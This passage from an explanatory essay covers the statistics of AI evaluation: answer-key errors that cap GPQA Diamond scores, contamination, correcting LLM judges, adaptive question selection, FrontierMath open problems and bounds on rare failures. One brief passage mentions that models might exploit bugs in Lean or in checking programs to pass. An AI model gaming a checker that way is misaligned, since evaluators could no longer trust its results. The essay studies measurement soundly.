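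The leader on Vals AI's list scores 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, which means it got 189 of the 198 questions right and missed nine. To have a statistically significant lead in a single run, a better model would have to get at least six of those nine right, even if it missed none of the questions the leader got right. It would therefore need at least 195 correct answers, or 98.5%. Whether any model can reach that score by answering correctly depends on how many of the nine questions have the right answer in the key.

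### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys, p the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m its chance of matching a wrong key. The sound questions contribute (1 − e)p to the score and the others contribute em, so

observed score = (1 − e)p + em

If the answer key is wrong for a fraction e of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e, because its answers to those questions are marked wrong. People usually mean this ceiling when they blame a plateau on label errors.

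In practice m is rarely zero. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which introduces a test of models' knowledge of UK public health guidance, includes a worked estimate. The researchers reviewed 800 randomly chosen questions by hand and judged about 5.5% of them invalid. Most of these had two equally good options but only one marked correct, so a knowledgeable model would pick that one about half the time. With e at 0.055 and m at 0.5, the ceiling is 94.5% + 2.75%, or about 97%.

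GPQA's creator estimates in the NYU post that between 74% and 100% of GPQA Diamond's questions are objectively sound. He guesses that the true figure is near the top of that range, because he thinks it is uncommon for two experts to agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert-checked solutions, gives a more direct estimate of how many answer keys are wrong. Its experts disagreed with the key on seven of the 198 questions, or 3.5%. If all seven keys are wrong and a model never matches them, the highest score it can get is 191 correct answers, or 96.5%.

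Land and Bikel arrive at a similar number without consulting any scientists. Their method looks for questions on which stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones do. Across all seven benchmarks, 81% of the questions it flagged were judged to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analysed. But an AI model made the judgements behind the 81%. Land and Bikel also treated every GPQA key as correct because they lacked the expertise to check, so nobody has confirmed that those six keys are wrong. A correctly keyed question that misleads only the strongest models would produce the same pattern.

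*Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary from Daily News, gives a much higher figure. It reports that an unnamed researcher found up to 12% of questions broken across GPQA and two other benchmarks, and that this explains why models had stopped at 92% to 93% on GPQA Diamond. Models have since passed that level. If 12% of Diamond's questions had wrong answer keys, a model scoring 96.3% would have to match the wrong key on more than two-thirds of them, even if it answered every sound question correctly. The 12% probably either doesn't apply to Diamond or includes many flaws that don't affect the answer.

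The best published scores are within one percentage point of the 96.5% ceiling. The top model on Vals AI's leaderboard scores 95.5%, OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for Astra in its own tests. The table shows what a score of 96.3% would mean if seven answer keys are wrong.

| Chance of matching a wrong key | Highest possible score | Accuracy on sound questions, given a score of 96.3% |
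|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 96.2% |

If Astra never matches a wrong key, its score on this test has almost no room to improve. Vals AI's leader would have only two genuine mistakes among its nine, so no better model could gain the six questions it needs. Published totals don't show which row of the table is right, but the individual answers would help. If the top models all miss the same few questions and agree on a different answer to each, the key is probably wrong.

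### Scores above the ceiling

Models do sometimes score above 1 − e. GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic problems, is a well-documented case. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked 300 of its questions. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the key to one more, so 9% were faulty and the ceiling should have been 91%. The 24 models they tested averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300, a score of 96.6%. (The paper's introduction puts the share of faulty questions at 5%, which would still make the ceiling lower than the average score.)

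The same data give a rough estimate of m. Cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so the faulty questions accounted for about five errors per model. Since there were 27 faulty questions, the models matched the key on about 22 of them, or 82%. The same calculation gives roughly 50% for both SVAMP, another arithmetic test, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test.

Many faulty questions are still answerable. In one of the GSM8K problems, a farmer has ten stalls and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls", but a reader who guesses what the writer meant can still reach the expected answer. GPQA's creator describes a physics question that attributes a mathematical object called a Kraus representation to a quantum state instead of a quantum channel, and also contains a wrong formula. A physicist told him that the intended answer was still recognisable. Flaws like these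 don't lower the highest score a model can achieve. The flaws in the seven GPQA Diamond questions are more serious, because the experts disagreed with the answer itself. The high matching rate on GSM8K is therefore probably a poor guide to those questions.

The NYU post also concludes that, above the true ceiling, a model can gain points only by predicting question writers' mistakes. GPQA's creator considers this a useful skill, since understanding other people's errors matters in many kinds of work. But it is a different skill from answering hard science questions, and a model that improved at it would appear on the leaderboard to be improving at science.

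A model may also score high because it has learned the test's answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists several forms of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. These include exact copies of questions, paraphrases, the documents that questions came from, and later discussions of the benchmark, all of which raise scores to different degrees. Test questions are easily exposed. For instance, the GPQA question about two short-lived quantum states appears in full, though without its answer, on Vals AI's public results page. A model can also memorize a question without this changing its answer, so finding test material in the training data doesn't establish how much the score has risen.

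Contamination can make a benchmark saturate early. Suppose two models would score 80% and 70% on unseen questions, and both have memorised the answers to the same half of the test. Their scores rise to 90% and 85%. The better model is still ahead, but the gap has halved and both scores are nearer the ceiling. This fits the finding of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026). The study gives each model both the original question and a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the question should do better on the original. Comparing exposed models with unexposed ones would not isolate the effect of contamination, because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the test.

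*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that a substantial part of six models' performance on MMLU comes from recognising memorised content. It also finds that searching the web for copies of the questions greatly underestimates the problem, because developers train on far more text than public search engines cover. Paraphrasing the questions makes word-for-word memory less useful, but a model that has learned a question's content from many different wordings may answer the paraphrase just as easily, and only new questions can detect that.

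Wrong answer keys can help reveal contamination, because knowledge of the subject alone would not lead a model to match them. Land and Bikel checked how often reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with labels that their method had identified as wrong. They used tests that ask which of several answers is better. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers had trained it on 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which overlap with the sources of these tests. Its training data may have included test material by accident, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

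Nobody has reported a similar result for GPQA Diamond. The best scores stop just below 96.5%, which is mild evidence that models haven't memorised the entire answer key, since a model that had would also reproduce the key's errors and score 100%. Models may still have memorised some of the questions.

### What remains after the key is cleaned

If label errors explain a plateau in scores, correcting the labels should eliminate the remaining mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues tested this on 15 older benchmarks, most of which developers regard as saturated. They call the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks, meaning tests on which a perfect score is possible.

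They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. If the question was sound but the answer key was wrong, they corrected the key. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table shows the average number of errors per model on some of these tests, before and after the cleaning.

| Test | Errors, original | Errors, cleaned | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
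|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

On eight of the 14 tests for which the paper gives this comparison, flaws in the benchmark caused more than half of the models' errors. But on almost every test, the models also made some real mistakes. One question describes somebody who regrets stirring coffee with a pen "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Vendrow and colleagues also found a systematic weakness in several models, which named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second.

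These were the leading models of January 2025, and newer ones may well avoid such mistakes. GSM8K was reputed to be saturated at about 95%, with the remaining errors blamed on the answer key, but the key explained only some of these models' errors. Without a clean key, readers of a leaderboard can't tell a model's genuine weaknesses from labelling mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues argue that because developers abandon a test once scores reach 90% to 95%, they have little incentive to remove the last few failures, even though a user in medicine or law may care more about those than about harder questions.

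The platinum versions also contain errors. Like other audits that start from models' mistakes, this one could miss a wrong answer key if every model gave the same wrong answer, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as minimums. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) later re-examined two of the benchmarks, using statistical patterns in models' answers to select 50 suspicious questions from each. An expert found 16 invalid questions among them that the platinum revision had missed. Some may have problems that Vendrow and colleagues weren't looking for, because the later study also counts a question as invalid if the scoring software rejects correct answers for their format.

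### When saturation means mastery

Saturation isn't always a defect. Akhtar and colleagues call it neutral, and say that scores near the ceiling of a valid test of a clearly defined skill may mean that models have mastered that skill. A driving test that nearly every experienced driver passes still shows whether someone can drive, even though it is useless for choosing a racing driver.

Scores on GPQA Diamond are fairly good evidence that models have mastered the kind of question it contains. If Recchia and colleagues' experts are right that seven of the answer keys are faulty, and the models never give the keyed answers to those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 189 of the 191 sound questions correctly, or 99%. Few people would have predicted that when GPT-4 was scoring 39%. The evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts broadly agree,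 so it doesn't show that models can design an experiment or answer questions that nobody has answered yet. Its strength also depends on how much of the score comes from contamination, which a fresh set of questions from the same kind of writers would help to measure.

Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a test with well-known but uncorrected flaws as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about models' abilities is settled. Of the 60 benchmarks in their survey, 40 had documented quality problems, including wrong answer keys, contamination and ambiguous questions.

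Whether a test is saturated also depends on the models being compared. GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the leading models, but on Vals AI's list GPT-5.4 scores 91.7% and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, scores 77.5%. That 14-point difference still helps a developer decide whether the cheaper model is good enough.

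## How far can scarce expert labels be stretched?

Once the best models saturate a test, evaluators need new expert work to tell them apart. Writing enough new questions to detect a 3-point gap could cost about $1 million. Some methods get more precision from each expert label, and others reduce the need for labels. How much they save depends on whether the experts would otherwise grade every model's outputs or write questions that can be reused for all later models.

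### Correcting a judge model

Essays, translations and medical advice have no answer key, so experts have to grade each output. A judge model is an AI model that does this grading in their place. It is fast and cheap, but it makes systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers, confident answers or its own writing.

Researchers often compare an LLM judge with experts on a small sample, report high agreement, and then treat all its verdicts as expert labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that this leads to false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". Even a small bias can cause the problem. Suppose two models both have a true score of 70%, but the judge passes 2 points more of one model's answers because they are longer. With 10,000 answers from each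 model, the standard error of the difference is 0.65 points, so this bias looks like a lead of about three standard errors.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction for any setting where a machine predicts something that is expensive to measure. The judge grades a large number of outputs, N. Experts grade a small random sample of n outputs from the same source, and the judge grades those too. The sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the evaluator subtracts that error:

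estimate = judge's average on the N outputs − average of (judge − expert) on the n outputs

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − expert)/n

Suppose a judge passes 74% of 50,000 answers. Experts grade another 200 and pass 140 of them, while the judge passes 148. The judge's pass rate is 4 points too high on these 200, so the corrected score for the 50,000 is 70%.

For right-or-wrong grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives Var(judge − expert) as the share of outputs where the two disagree, minus the square of the judge's average bias. If the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of answers and has an average bias of 4 percentage points, this is 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.098. Dividing by 200, adding the small contribution from the 50,000 judged answers and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The 200 expert grades alone would give a standard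 error of 3.2 points, and the evaluator would need about 420 expert grades to reach 2.2 without the judge.

The correction is valid only if the expert grades were not used to build the judge. A developer who adjusts a judge's instructions until it matches the experts on 200 answers can't use those same answers to measure its errors. Arawjo finds that judging tools rarely keep the data for these two steps separate.

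A poor judge can make the estimate worse, because its verdicts add more noise than they remove. Later versions of the method therefore multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. When N is much larger than n, the best weight and the resulting variance are

λ = Cov(judge, expert) / Var(judge)

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(expert)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades. With this weight, n expert labels are worth n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about 1.7, and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software also refuses to report any statistics with fewer than 15 expert labels, partly because false findings are hardest to control on samples that small.

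When comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the judge's score differences and the experts' score differences. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of expert labels saved is about the square of this correlation. They tested the method on six machine-translation datasets. The correlation may be lower than for a single system. A judge's scores for one system can match the experts' partly because both are lower on texts that are hard to translate, but this effect cancels out when comparing two translations of the same text.

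A simpler procedure can do just as well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises evaluators to first use automatic scores to organise the human sample, and to add further corrections only if they are worth the extra effort. One way is to divide the outputs into those the judge passed and those it failed, and have experts grade a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. In the example, that means grading 148 passes and 52 fails. The standard error is then 2.1 points, the same as with the best weight λ, and the evaluator only has to calculate a weighted average.

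### Why judges help least with the newest models

The judge in this example agrees with experts 90% of the time and grades a model that answers 70% of questions correctly. The same judge becomes less useful as models improve. The figures in the table are for 200 expert labels, unlimited judge verdicts, and a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of answers and wrongly rejects another 5%.

| Model's true score | Standard error, experts alone | With judge, full weight | With judge, best weight | Expert labels this is worth |
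|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 477 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 379 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 249 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 201 |

At a true score of 90%, 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The judge also marks 100 as wrong, but half of those are right. At a true score of 95%, the judge marks every wrong answer as right, so it is almost useless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than expert labels alone only for some combinations of the model's score and the judge's error rates.

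In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of expert labels, however many verdicts it gives. They also prove that no other unbiased method can beat the best-weighted correction if it relies on random samples and treats the judge's grades as a black box. Even at the limit, the standard error falls by only 29%, because it shrinks with the square root of the effective number of labels.

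The limit applies only to the last two rows of the table, and both are well below it. The first two rows are exempt because the judge agrees with the experts more often than the model is right. A judge could get near a factor of two by catching every wrong answer and erring only by rejecting right ones. If the model scored 90% and such a judge agreed with the experts 90% of the time, each expert label would be worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

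New models are the hardest case because evaluators must choose a judge from existing models, and a new model is often better than all of them. The gain is even smaller if the judge is simply a weaker version of the new model, meaning that the new model correctly answers every question the judge would, and some others. For questions with two possible answers, Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge saves at most one expert label in nine.

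Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the key for 100 true-or-false questions, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 questions right plus 5 more, so its true score is 85%. Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so its true score is 95%. Model A disagrees with the key on 5 questions and Model B on 15, and each disagreement is marked as an error, so the judge gives Model A 95% and Model B 85%.

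Dorner and colleagues ran experiments with models from 2024 on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test where experts choose the better of two replies. Using a model as a judge more than doubled the effective number of expert labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU the gain was often far smaller. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a right-or-wrong verdict helped somewhat, but the gain stayed within the limit when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

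A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more expert labels. If it makes half as many, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Such a judge is possible even for the newest models when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Expert tests often meet neither condition. For example, a judge that could reliably grade a chemistry answer without a key could usually answer the question too.

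### Choosing the most informative questions

A benchmark gives every question the same weight, but a question that nearly every model gets right tells an evaluator little about a strong one. Item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, also allows for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer follows a logistic curve:

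P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is at that point. If a is 2, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

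Statisticians measure the value of this clue with Fisher information, which for this curve is a²P(1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the total information from all the questions asked. As with whole tests, a question is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A hundred such questions can replace more than 500 equally discriminating ones that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly. Doubling a question's discrimination at the 50% point quadruples its information.

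Adaptive testing chooses questions one at a time. The software starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, asks the question that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions. Some school exams work the same way. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the procedure to safety tests.

An earlier method, tinyBenchmarks (2024), gave every model the same small set of questions. According to Yauney and colleagues, it used item response theory to group questions with similar response patterns, then kept the question closest to the centre of each group. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues instead select questions separately for each model. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six public benchmarks,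 then tested the method on 61 to 94 training snapshots from each of six other models.

The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with two older methods. Rank error measures how far off a score is in predicting a model's position on a different benchmark of the same skill. Variation measures how much the scores fluctuate from one snapshot to the next. Lower is better for both.

| Questions per benchmark | Older method | Rank error, older | Rank error, Fluid | Variation, older | Variation, Fluid |
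|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Anchor Points | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | Anchor Points | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, Fluid Benchmarking predicts ranks only slightly better than tinyBenchmarks, but its scores are five times steadier. Hofmann and colleagues report that on MMLU it predicts better and its scores vary less than random sampling with fifty times as many questions. They attribute the better predictions mainly to scoring models by ability instead of accuracy, and the steadiness to choosing questions adaptively.

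Most of this saving is in computing time. Experts have already written the questions and the answer key, so if running the model takes little compute, an evaluator can ask it every question. Adaptive selection saves expert time when a specialist has to grade each answer, because there are fewer answers to grade.

The method also needs results from many earlier models to estimate how difficult each question is, and a new expert test has none. To measure the strongest models, it needs questions of the right difficulty, and a saturated test has few left. On GPQA Diamond, most of the questions that the best models still miss may have wrong answer keys. A wrong key often shows up as low discrimination, and Hofmann and colleagues found many mislabelled questions this way. The method therefore tends not to select such questions, but it can't replace them with hard questions that have correct keys.

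Adaptive selection also makes plain accuracy misleading, since a model given harder questions will answer more of them wrong. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) combines past results with adaptive selection while keeping the confidence intervals valid for large samples. On two collections of benchmarks, the method matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions. However, the intervals are only for accuracy on the fixed set of questions, not on similar questions outside it.

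### Combining benchmarks and subjects

Evaluators can also reuse the labels in tests that have already been scored. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats whole benchmarks much as item response theory treats questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has one ability, and Epoch AI fits these numbers to the models' existing scores. The models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is some overlap.

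Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and an intermediate one scores 80%. The intermediate model scores only 10% on a hard test, where a new model scores 60%. If both tests have the same slope, the intermediate model is 1.4 log-odds units above the old one, and the new model is 2.6 units above the intermediate one. The old and new models are therefore 4.0 units apart, although they have no test in common. The new model should score about 98% on the easy test. Researchers can measure a long history of progress this way, even though each test was useful for only part of it.

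This calculation assumes that a single ability accounts for the scores on both tests. If the middling model had been specially trained for the easy test, the new model's estimated lead over the old one would be too large. Epoch AI's results by field show that the assumption is only approximate, since Astra leads overall but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted one ability across all six of their benchmarks than when they fitted a separate ability for each. Allowing several abilities at once also gave worse results, so adding dimensions doesn't necessarily help.

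Wrong answer keys distort such scales most near the top. Artificial Analysis gives Astra a score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, or log-odds of 3.3. If seven keys are wrong and Astra never matches them, its accuracy on the remaining questions is 99.8%, or log-odds of 6.2. A curve that assumes models can reach 100% would therefore underestimate Astra's ability, though results from other tests would partly correct this.

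Hierarchical Bayesian models share information between groups without assuming that the groups are all alike. HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies them to AI evaluations, where questions are grouped into subjects and subjects into wider fields. For small grouped tests, Bowyer and colleagues used a simple hierarchical model in which each group's accuracy varies around a common average.

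The estimate for a subject with few questions stays close to the average. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 70% across subjects, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them. If a beta distribution describes that spread, using it is equivalent to adding 20 questions to each subject, 14 of them answered correctly. A model that gets all five questions right in a small subject then has an estimated accuracy of 19/25, or 76%, instead of 100%. With 90 right out of 100, the estimate would be 104/120, or 87%, much closer to the raw score of 90%.

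On average, these estimates are more accurate than the raw scores. They are less reliable for a subject in which a model is exceptional, because the estimate for that subject moves towards the average unless there are enough questions to show the difference. The amount of adjustment also depends on how much performance varies between subjects, which is hard to estimate from a few subjects.

### Problems without an answer key

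Some tasks need no stored answer because a computer can check the solution. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, software checks every step of a proof. Errors in an expert's answer key therefore can't lower a model's score, and the same checker can grade any number of attempts. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

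FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026 and uses a separate checking program for each problem. *About FrontierMath* explains that most problems ask for a specific mathematical object that is very hard to find but easy to check, such as a whole-number solution to an equation. Epoch AI chose not to use Lean partly because some problems are hard to express in it and a model might find a solution but fail to formalise it. It also worried that models could exploit bugs in Lean.

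Epoch AI tests the programs on solved variants of the problems, but some programs accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, the mathematician Daniel Litt warns that some may check for something weaker than the problem requires, or have flaws that a model can exploit. A mathematician therefore confirms each solution before Epoch AI adds it to the total.

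One confirmed solution to a problem with no published answer is strong evidence of what a model can do. The model can't have memorised the answer, and it has almost no chance of guessing it if the problem is well designed. The solution may still be less impressive than it looks. Litt thinks some answers may be implicit in existing papers and others may come from applying more computing power to known methods.

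Failures are much harder to interpret, since some of the problems probably have no solution. A program can often check whether a proposed object is right, but it can't confirm that none exists. A model that correctly concludes there is none gets credit only if it produces a proof that mathematicians accept. Epoch AI's rough guess is that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable. On that estimate, a model that solved 5 out of 50 problems could have a success rate of 11% to 17% on the solvable ones, before allowing for chance. Litt points out that nobody will know when the benchmark is saturated.

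Chance also affects the results, because Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 34% chance of solving it at least once. Anyone can buy access to the checking programs, though at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. A company with access can run its model on a problem as many times as it likes, so readers can't infer the model's usual success rate from a solution the company announces.

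These problems are poorly suited to comparing models. If one model solves three problems that another fails, and fails one that the other solves, the exact test gives p = 0.625. Epoch AI also retires each problem once it is solved, because solving it again wouldn't be a discovery. This removes the easiest problems, so later models face a harder set. A newer model could therefore solve fewer problems even if it is better at mathematics. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for individual models.

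The collection also covers only part of mathematics, leaning towards combinatorics and number theory, and towards finding examples and counterexamples. A program can check a counterexample to a conjecture, but not an ordinary written proof that the conjecture is true. Thomas Bloom, another member of the editorial board, expects solutions to arrive in batches as new models come out, with long gaps between batches. He advises readers to look at whether a solution uses new methods and whether those methods solve other problems. A mathematician has to read the solution to judge that, and the answer may take years to become clear.

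## What does a test with no failures prove about rare failures?

A developer might run a model through 1,000 test conversations and find nothing harmful. A test of that size could easily miss a rare failure, meaning harmful behaviour that occurs in a very small share of uses, such as one in 100,000. The usual standard error is zero for a perfect score, so another simple calculation is needed to show how high the failure rate could still be.

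### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability f on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is high, a clean test takes a lot of luck. A clean test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest rate that remains possible:

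highest remaining rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate f after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this shortcut, called the rule of three, to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero, and advise using it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

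| Trials without a failure | Exact bound | Rule of three | Failures a day still possible at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7.0% | 7.3% | 700,000 |
| 198 | 1.50% | 1.52% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 10 |

The first two rows match the sizes of the private FrontierMath Tier 4 set and GPQA Diamond. For 41 trials with no failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 8.6%, because it splits the 5% between its two ends, while the rule of three uses all of it for the upper limit.

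A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. A model that fails in 0.2% of uses still has a 14% chance of completing 1,000 trials without failing. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that failure happens about 100 times a day. A tester needs about 300,000 trials, or 43 minutes of use at that rate, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

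### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build safety-critical software ran into this limit decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

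In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar rate. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed, or 1.14 million years with one copy running continuously. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. To support the claimed failure rate with 95% confidence, the test would have to run three times as long with no failures.

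Engineers can try to shorten the test by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

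A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long run without failures to be confident that it hasn't. Retraining an AI model after a failure creates the same difficulty, because the earlier failure-free trials tested a different model.

Butler and Finelli also examined redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can assume independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, errors coincided far more often than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others.

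Joint failures can also be too rare for testing to reveal. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. Similarly, a separate filter for an AI system's harmful outputs may miss exactly the cases that the model gets wrong.

Regulators avoided demanding proof that testing couldn't provide. Littlewood and Strigini describe aviation guidance that prescribed good development practice and set no numerical target for software errors. British nuclear guidelines didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of that failure rate. Separate safety mechanisms then have to reduce the remaining risk.

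Stricter targets have appeared since. A follow-up paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), reports that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure rate of one in 10 million demands, while the design for a newer reactor required one in a billion. The ability to verify such claims had not improved to match. The paper also argues that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developers can do, so it is not the same for all software.

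### How far must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

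This is the least demanding version of the question, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test and the goal is only to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the cars are 20% safer, a test with 80% power needs about 11 billion miles to show that they are safer, which would take the same fleet 500 years. If they are 5% safer, it needs 215 billion miles.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% is also slow. The relative precision of a count depends on how many events the tester has seen, and a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, and safer cars would need even more.

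In a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) argued that testers could count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He said about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Kalra and Paddock give a similar figure of 1.6 million crash-free miles for the rate of reported crashes.

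Bishop's proposal makes the test practical, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. If driverless cars crashed less often but at higher speed, they could have a low crash rate and still have a high death rate. Methods that extrapolate from common AI failures to rare ones depend on a similar assumption.

### Can earlier evidence tighten the bound?

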